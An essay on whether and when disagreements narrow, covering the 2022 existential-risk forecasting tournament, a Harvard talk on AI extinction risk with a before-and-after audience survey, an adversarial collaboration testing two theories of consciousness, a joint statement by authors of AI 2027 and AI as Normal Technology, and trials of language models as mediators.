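An onlooker can gain even if neither of them moves. A common way to score a probability p is by its squared error, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If two people give p and q, then

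average of their two scores − score of their average = ((p − q)/2)².

For estimates of 40% and 2%, the difference is 0.036, whether or not the catastrophe happens. An onlooker who doesn't know whom to trust therefore does better, on average, by adopting 21% than by picking Ada's or Ben's estimate at random. If Ada and Ben had already compromised on 21%, the onlooker would have the same number but wouldn't know how far apart they had been.

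### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's written arguments. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

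Rewarding persuasion only when it improves accuracy should stop people from winning by rhetoric alone. But nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers also asked participants to predict other participants' answers, because they could score those predictions immediately.

By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that very few participants changed their views during the tournament, so the starting medians were probably similar. Of all the risks, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

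The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, which dealt only with AI, gave people much longer to discuss the arguments than the tournament did, and their estimates still moved very little. Lack of time therefore can't be the main reason the gap persisted, though it may have kept some people in the tournament from changing their minds. Critics of the tournament say that participants engaged too briefly with the arguments about AI, and they had less time for AI because they also had to cover pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

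Tournament participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also gave higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Part of the disagreement about AI therefore seems to reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general, which an argument about AI wouldn't change.

The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The organisers suspect that people look for evidence that suits them when they won't be proved wrong soon enough to be embarrassed. They may be right, but someone who thinks today's systems are harmless and later ones will be deadly would make the same pattern of forecasts without any bias.

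The participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every existential risk. This doesn't show that the low estimates are better, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants put a risk at about 1%, and everyone assumes that the others agree with them, someone who says 1% will predict the others' answers better than someone who says 30%, regardless of which estimate is closer to the actual risk.

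Short-run accuracy is a fairer test, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the questions that had answers by mid-2025. An onlooker who trusts the two groups equally could average their medians to get about 1.7%, which makes the tournament more useful to such a person than to its participants.

### A talk at Harvard

The tournament's participants were chosen for their existing knowledge, and people with less fixed opinions may be easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

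In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compared the anonymous answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave immediately before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Afterwards, respondents also said how much they had known about the subject before that day.

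| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Two people account for the fall among the experts, so it could easily be due to chance.

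People who knew less changed their estimates more, but this did not narrow the disagreement. Before the talk, estimates had no significant relationship with familiarity. Afterwards, people who had been less familiar with the subject tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). The audience's estimates were already much higher than AI researchers' before the talk, and the gap widened afterwards.

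The table may exaggerate the link between familiarity and movement. The question about familiarity came after the talk, so people whose opinions had just changed might have decided in retrospect that they had known only a little. The study also had no control group. The speaker was one of its two authors, and listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even when answering anonymously.

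Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and rose most among those who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs, but people also become more confident when they hear a good speaker who is wrong. A better study would send a random half of the audience to hear a sceptic such as Yann LeCun. If newcomers moved towards whichever speaker they heard, the study would show that the speakers were persuasive, and onlookers would learn nothing about AI from it.

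### Two theories of consciousness

Beliefs about mind should be harder to change than forecasts, because people hold them for philosophical reasons as well as scientific ones. The best test so far is an adversarial collaboration between supporters of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. It began at a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, and *Nature* published the results of its first experiment in April 2025.

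Stanislas Dehaene is the main developer of global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain processes most information unconsciously, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to many brain regions at once. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's power to affect itself as a whole, and locates it mainly in a "hot zone" towards the back of the brain.

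The theories also have different implications for machines. Dehaene and two colleagues argued in 2017 that consciousness comes from particular kinds of information processing, which a machine could in principle carry out. According to IIT, an ordinary digital computer has practically no consciousness whatever program it runs, because consciousness depends on how the computer's physical parts affect one another. People who disagree about the two theories are therefore likely to disagree about computational functionalism too.

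Rival consciousness theorists could keep disagreeing partly because each side designed its own experiments. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes a survey of more than 400 consciousness experiments, in which the design alone was usually enough to predict which theory the results would support. In the collaboration, the theorists and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing, and registered both before analysing the data. Neutral laboratories then ran the experiments.

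*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

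| Question | Workspace theory | IIT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which regions reveal what the person sees? | The front must carry the information | The back carries it best, and the front adds nothing | Both showed whether the image was a face or an object, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it stays | Some sites at the back stayed active, while the front responded when the image appeared but not when it disappeared |
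| Which regions act together? | The front links up briefly with areas that recognise faces or objects | Areas at the back stay synchronised | The planned measure supported neither, though an exploratory one found brief links with the front |

The missing second burst was the worst result for workspace theory. When a blank screen replaces an image, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should register it, but none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern. The worst result for IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back. Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence.

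Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", advised the organisers and warned them that adversaries don't change their minds. When a result goes against them, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it. At the public presentation in June 2023, Melanie Boly, a supporter of IIT, said the results corroborated the theory's claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. Dehaene joked that he was following Kahneman's advice and said he was happy with the results too.

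Both had explanations for their failed predictions. Boly thought limited sampling might have missed the synchrony, and the study did have only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. Dehaene suspected that people's minds had wandered before the image disappeared. A later defence of his theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that every image was clearly visible, so the experiment could not test the theory's central claims about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

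A theorist's after-the-fact explanation can still be right. Ferrante and colleagues accept that the shortage of electrodes may have affected the result on synchrony. They are less willing to excuse the missing burst, because their methods detected such bursts elsewhere in the brain and picked up strong responses at the front when the same images appeared. The complaint about visible images is accurate, but Dehaene knew the design when he agreed to the predictions.

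New experiments can test some of these explanations. The collaboration's second experiment flashes images at people who are busy with a video game, so that they miss some of the images. In 2025 the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* reported that the team was analysing the results. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from the brain in more detail. If those recordings also show no lasting synchrony, a shortage of electrodes will be a much less plausible explanation.

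The collaboration did not bring the two sides together, and the public argument got worse after the 2023 presentation, when critics questioned whether IIT was a scientific theory. But both sides now have to account for particular results that neither can blame on a rival's experiment. The organisers had also hoped to include higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it, but they couldn't find predictions that differed enough from those of workspace theory to test.

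Onlookers may have gained the most. Anil Seth told Scientific American that the proponents would probably not change their minds, but that the results could change the wider community's consensus. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) reports that Kahneman made the same case for adversarial collaborations in general. This is plausible, and polling neuroscientists before and after the next results could test it.

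Even a clear winner would have left the question about machines open. As Nautilus points out, the predictions were about where and when the brain does certain things, not about either theory's core claims. Dehaene could give up his claim about the prefrontal cortex and still keep workspace theory. If workspace theory had passed every test, a supporter of IIT could have accepted that human brains use a workspace and still denied that a computer with one would feel anything.

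One disagreement did end at the 2023 presentation. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch had bet David Chalmers that within 25 years science would find the brain activity responsible for consciousness. Koch conceded and gave Chalmers the wine they had bet. The bet had a deadline, and both men could tell who had won. Koch, who was one of IIT's representatives in the collaboration, could also concede without giving up that theory.

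### The joint statement on AI's next few years

Forecasts of AI capability have deadlines too, so disagreements about them should be easier to settle. In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a two-day workshop where Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, met a co-author of *AI 2027*. With the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

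The result was Asterisk Magazine's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement that authors from both sides published in November 2025. It lists eleven points of agreement, many of which depend on the concept of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will spread gradually, as other technologies have, until strong AGI exists. They expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They all think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

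They also agree on a good deal of policy. Because nobody has solved alignment, they think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also think developers should accept independent audits and governments should watch for rapid improvement that a company keeps secret.

They still disagree about whether automating AI research would lead to superintelligence, as *AI 2027* predicts, and about whether people could control superhuman systems with the wrong goals. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI are 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

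The statement gives no risk estimates, so we can't tell from it whether they changed. The *AI 2027* team had moved its dates for strong AGI two to four years later since April 2025, slightly closer to the other side's view, but it attributes this to events and a better forecasting model. The discussion itself doesn't seem to have changed anyone's numbers. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people committed to one worldview find the other hard to understand.

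The statement is much better at showing where people disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. They also say that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one. These admissions are valuable because they make it harder to explain the evidence away later.

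Onlookers have more reason to believe a forecast that both sides accept than one that only one side makes, but both sides can be wrong. For instance, they agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after they agreed on this, OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts. It is debatable whether mathematics counts as science here, and whether a model discovers something "independently" when a company has set it to work. If the forecast is wrong, both sides will have underestimated AI, though the mistake will be more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor.

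### AI systems as mediators

Collaborations of this kind take a long time, and AI systems might shorten them. The best-known trials concern ordinary opinions. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model as a mediator for small groups in Britain discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote down an opinion, and the model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. The members criticised the leading draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were less divided afterwards.

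A statement that everyone can support is useful for deciding what to do, but people may support it because it is vague about what they disagree on. Ada and Ben could both sign a statement that AI carries serious risks that deserve more research, even if their estimates stayed at 40% and 2%.

AI systems can also change people's minds about facts. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans talked with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, and it responded to the particular evidence each person found convincing. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. This suggests that even settled views can change when there are good answers to the reasons behind them. Such answers exist for most conspiracy theories, but disagreements about superintelligence often depend on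 things that haven't happened yet.

Neither trial was an adversarial collaboration, because the participants did not design a test together. The company that trained an AI mediator would also have an interest in the outcome of a dispute about AI risk. If the two sides converged, it would be hard to know whether they had learned something or the model was simply persuasive.

Giving the model tasks that both sides can check would be safer. It could flag where two people mean different things by AGI, draft questions with deadlines, or record what each person says would change their mind. AI models have already mapped clashing arguments in podcast interviews, but the speakers had no chance to correct the maps. A trial could randomly assign half the pairs of opponents to work with a model and half to work without one. The organisers would then compare the two groups on how far their estimates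 moved, whether each person could describe the other's view to the other's satisfaction, and how accurate their short-run forecasts were.

### When estimates can come closer

Estimates are most likely to converge when the question will be answered soon, the participants agree beforehand on what each answer would mean, and they don't already have settled views. Suppose one person is 90% sure of some claim about AI and another is 10% sure. Both agree in advance that a certain test result would be four times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. If the test gives that result, they should move to 97% and 31%. After three such results, they should be at 99.8% and 88%.

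Each condition matters in this example. If the tests take seven years each, the two people will disagree for decades. If the doubter decides that each result was equally likely under either view, he will stay at 10%. Someone who started at 0.1% would reach only 6% after all three results, even if she interpreted each one as agreed.

Disagreements about capability come closest to meeting these conditions. The joint statement shows that both sides expect the same events over the next year or two, so questions about that period may be useless, and the best questions lie a few years ahead. One could ask whether, by the end of 2029, an outside auditor would find AI research at a leading company moving at least three times as fast as in 2025. *AI 2027* should give this a far higher probability than Narayanan and Kapoor would. Both sides would have to say beforehand how much either answer would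 change their forecasts.

They would probably still move less than people with no reputation at stake. An organiser who wanted estimates to converge should therefore also invite people like Timothy Gowers, who did not know how worried he should be. Since people with the same view of capability can disagree about its consequences, each question should also have a high value of discrimination, meaning its answer is expected to change the gap between participants' risk estimates.

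Disagreements about consciousness can narrow only partly. Experiments can gradually settle which brain regions matter, especially if researchers agree on how to combine the results. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes another adversarial collaboration, involving IIT and two other theories, that will use Bayesian methods to compare how well registered predictions fit the data. But there is no agreed test for whether a computer could be conscious. A supporter of IIT would look at the hardware, a supporter of workspace theory would look at how the system processes information, and someone who agreed with Searle would not accept any behaviour as proof.

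Even if people can't agree on whether computers can be conscious, structured elicitation can show whether that question affects their risk estimates, which may be enough for a discussion of risk. An organiser can ask people for two estimates, one assuming that computers can be conscious and one assuming that they can't. If someone gives 20% both times, their belief about consciousness doesn't affect their risk estimate, and they can stop arguing about it with people who give different numbers. If someone gives 20% and 0.1%, their estimate depends heavily on a belief that no experiment is likely to settle soon.

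The simulation hypothesis meets none of the conditions, except perhaps that some people have no settled view of it. Simulators could fake the result of any test. Elicitation can still separate the parts of Bostrom's argument. Two people may both give the hypothesis a 1% chance, one because she thinks simulated people would not be conscious and the other because he thinks no advanced civilisation would choose to run the simulations. The discovery that programs can be conscious would change only her estimate.
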